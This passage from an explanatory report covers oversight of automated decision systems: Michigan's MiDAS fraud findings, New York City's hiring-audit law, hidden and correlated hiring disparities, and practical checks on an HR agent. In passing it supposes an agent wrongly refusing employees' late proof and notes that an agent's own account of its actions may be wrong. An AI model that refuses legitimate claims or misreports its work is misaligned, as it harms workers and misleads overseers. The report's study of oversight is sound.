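Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that the agency didn't listen. The court couldn't tell whether he had told the current director, her predecessor or both.

The appeal results should also have been a warning. Judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that came before them, according to a state audit that FOX 17 covered, and reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest. But they also sided with the agency in only 21 percent of its other cases, so managers might not have seen the fraud losses as unusual. Appeals settled only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7 percent of the total, and the queue for hearings passed 26,000 in April 2015.

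The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic fraud decisions shut off around August 2015. According to a later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, she did so because staff had alerted her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September, a U.S. Labor Department official warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make these findings. She disputed this, and in November the department formally found that the practice had violated federal regulations.

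The shut-off came 22 months after the launch. A consulting firm, CSG, had earlier urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. That reluctance was probably the agency's best safeguard. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each automated recommendation, but the agency didn't require this.

Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. This rule would have helped people whose findings came from MiDAS alone, but not those whose cases an investigator got wrong.

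#### What the lawsuits achieved

The lawsuits mostly came too late to stop the automated decisions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal suit in February 2017. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) described the terms as codifying changes it had made since August 2015. But the settlement did commit the agency to suspend collections and recheck old findings. By August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

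Claimants began a class action in the state courts in 2015, and the state announced a $20 million settlement in 2022 (State of Michigan, 2022). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the Court of Claims approved it in January 2024 for about 3,000 people. The class was that small partly because Michigan's Supreme Court had excluded anyone from whom the state first collected money before 9 March 2015.

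In Cahoo's suit, the judge refused to certify a class, which left a handful of individual claims. A federal appeals court then ruled for Moffet-Massey and Geskey because no earlier case had clearly established that notices and appeal procedures like those in this case were unlawful, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The court expressly left open whether the notices violated the Constitution, so after years of litigation the claimants still had no answer to their main question about the two officials.

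### New York City's compulsory audits

Lawmakers can require outside audits, which don't depend on staff reporting problems. New York City did this for hiring and promotion software in Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

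The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace "discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters do none of these things and skip the audit. The US principal-basis test for federal hiring has a similar weakness, because agencies judge the quality of their own reviewers.

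In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an examination of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, describing the enforcement as "ineffective". The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

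The Comptroller's staff found more problems because they checked the same documents more carefully. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. It replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and too few resources for more than a complaint-driven approach. It fully accepted 10 of 13 recommendations, but declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Those refusals are hard to defend, because when most test calls are misrouted, a low number of complaints is very weak evidence of how many employers break the law.

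The city oversees its own AI in a similar way, relying on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

Better enforcement wouldn't widen what the audits measure. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that they cover only unequal selection by race and gender. If the invented city's agent wrongly refused 60 late proofs, it could still pass the audit as long as the refusals were spread evenly across those groups.

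### What pooled results conceal

The audits compare groups using an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant.

Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs. For one job it recommends 80 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, and for the other it does the reverse. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5. If the auditor pools the two jobs, the tool has recommended 120 of 200 people in each group, and the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity.

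Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a less clear-cut case of this pattern in real data. They studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, using records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants by comparing how they play online games with how an employer's current staff play them. Overall, the tools recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which meets the standard. But when the researchers analysed each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions fell below it for Black applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

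The researchers counted only people who reported their race, which most did not, and only positions with at least 30 such people, so they probably missed some cases. They want regulators to require results for each position. New York's guidance instead gives an example of a vendor pooling data from several employers. Pooling is cheaper and gives larger samples, but it can hide the differences an audit is supposed to find.

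### Errors that several employers share

Bommasani and colleagues also followed people who applied to more than one employer. Among those who applied to four positions, the vendor's software recommended rejecting 10 percent from all four. Among those who applied to ten, it recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten.

The software rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If ten employers each rejected applicants independently at that rate, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten. This comparison is too simple because rejection rates vary widely between positions. The researchers accounted for this and still found significantly more applicants rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would produce.

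Rejections looked independent under the same comparison in an earlier experiment, in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the types of job and the countries, so the single vendor may not fully explain the difference in results. One likely mechanism is that Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect her applications to several employers.

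Ten employers may all be right to reject the same applicant as unsuited to the work. The researchers didn't measure job performance, but they ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models and found that each person would have passed at least 52, so nobody was unsuitable for everything. Applicants would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below one in 1,000, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

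Employers that use different language models may have a milder version of the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market in which each firm picks a model at random to rank applicants. With 20 firms that each consider a quarter of the applicants, about 0.3 percent of people would be passed over by every firm if the rankings were independent. With language models, the figure was about 20 percent. It was somewhat higher when all the firms used the newest models or models from one company. This result, too, measures agreement rather than error. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) discusses how shared biases can exclude some groups more often than others.

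No employer can find such a pattern in its own files, because each sees only one of the ten rejections. The vendor could see all ten, and so could a regulator with access to the vendor's records. Pymetrics gave outside researchers its data and kept no power to veto their findings, but Bommasani and colleagues had to negotiate for the data, and few vendors have a reason to share theirs on those terms.

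### Oversight after approval

Yearly audits aren't enough for a system that acts all day, and public bodies seldom check even that often. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies about how they oversee digital projects. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility give or refuse approval in response to events such as a new project, a new kind of data or a new feature. Officials don't generally regard oversight as a continuing task after that decision. Some project teams cut back their plans before these units could object.

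Under this arrangement, a new feature in an HR agent would prompt a check, but a new pay rule might not, because the agent hasn't changed. Australian officials missed the change from "must" to "may" in much the same way. A vendor's update to the underlying model could also go unchecked if nobody in the agency treats it as a new version.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that the departments that use an agent should do much of the continuous oversight, with some central control to catch departments whose judgment the agent has begun to shape. They also want screens that an HR officer can understand without learning technical measures. This is plausible, but a study of six officials recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated can't establish that it would work. The officials also reported that staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and saw oversight duties as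 a burden, and the proposal would give those staff more of them.

#### Decision logs

A useful log records which files the agent opened, what it changed, who approved the change, and which versions of the rules, instructions and model it used. MiDAS kept a cruder record, but it cast doubt on an agency witness's claim that an examiner had found Kristen Mendyk guilty of fraud. Each stage of her case was marked "batch", the label for automatic steps, and the stages had changed within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

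The surrounding software should write the log, because an agent's own account may be wrong, as Roy and colleagues found with hiring models. With such a log, the city could find out in minutes how often its agent refused late proof without opening the attachment. Courts and auditors have used such records effectively for older systems, but nobody seems to have published a test of how many errors the records reveal for personnel agents.

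#### Rerunning test cases

The city's lawyers and HR officers could agree on the right way to handle, say, 40 invented files. Staff would run the agent on them after every change to the pay rules or to the agent's instructions, tools or model. Several files should include proof that arrived late for a good reason, which the employee explains in ordinary words.

Each file needs more than one run, because an agent can handle the same file differently each time. If it mishandles a file in one run out of ten, twenty runs have an 88 percent chance of revealing the fault at least once, compared with 10 percent for a single run. Computing is cheap, so most of the cost is the lawyers' time.

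The expected answers to test cases have to change when the law does, or an agent that still applies the old rule will pass. The simulation with pymetrics models shows that rerunning cases on a large scale is practical, but those models were easier to test than agents because they gave the same answer every time.

#### Counting overturned decisions

The Australian promotions are the best evidence that counting overturned decisions works. The method needs little data if they are normally rare. Suppose one appeal in 100 usually succeeds, and then 5 of the next 50 do. The probability of that by chance is under one in 5,000, so a manager should look for a cause without waiting for the year-end figures.

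Counts should be broken down by type of decision and by reason, since a surge among late proofs can disappear in the total for all HR decisions. The number of people who could have appealed also matters, as does whether they knew their rights, because an overturn rate of zero means little if employees don't know they can appeal. In Michigan, roughly 93 percent of the fraud findings were never appealed, and most of them were wrong.

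#### Stopping and repairing

An employer needs somebody who can stop an agent without first proving that it is wrong. She also has to be able to stop what the agent has already set in motion. Michigan turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but it went on taking money from Mendyk's wages and tax refunds until July 2016. The manager in charge of collecting overpayments testified that she had no power to stop collections. (Mendyk later signed a settlement admitting fraud, though she maintained that she had misreported her wages by mistake.)

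A payroll officer in the city who suspects that the agent is wrongly refusing late proofs should be able to withdraw its permission to set pay steps while it keeps answering questions about parking. She also needs a list of everyone it has put on step 1, so that the city can reopen all their cases at once instead of waiting for 60 complaints. Discretionary decisions take longer to correct than Robodebt's debts did, because an officer would have to review each of the 60 files, and some of the reasons for lateness may not amount to good cause.

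### What the checks cost

An auditor who spends half an hour on each of the city's 150 files needs 75 hours a year, about two weeks' work. A small employer with 40 personnel decisions a year should skip the formula and have someone read them all. Lawyers who check the rules independently cost more per hour, but are needed only when the rules or the agent change.

Managers who count overturned decisions may push officers toward whatever outcome is least likely to be overturned. Officers will learn to grant every waiver if only refusals lead to appeals, or to refuse if auditors question only waivers. An employer can reduce this pressure by sampling both refusals and waivers, and by asking whether the officer considered the person's reasons rather than whether the auditor would have decided the same way. Even so, an officer who expects an audit may write a better explanation without giving the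 case any more thought.

An agent's log also records what staff do, such as which officer approved a draft in four seconds. Managers could use it to discipline staff for working as fast as the managers demanded. Employees have good reason to want limits on who can read the log and on how long the employer keeps the medical letters the agent opened.

Stopping an agent on suspicion will sometimes be a mistake, and new employees may wait longer for their pay while officers work through the files by hand. The employer can limit that harm by paying people provisionally and correcting the amount later. Mistakenly placing a technician on step 4 for a month costs the city about $400, while mistakenly leaving her on step 1 costs her roughly $42,800 over nine years if nobody checks.
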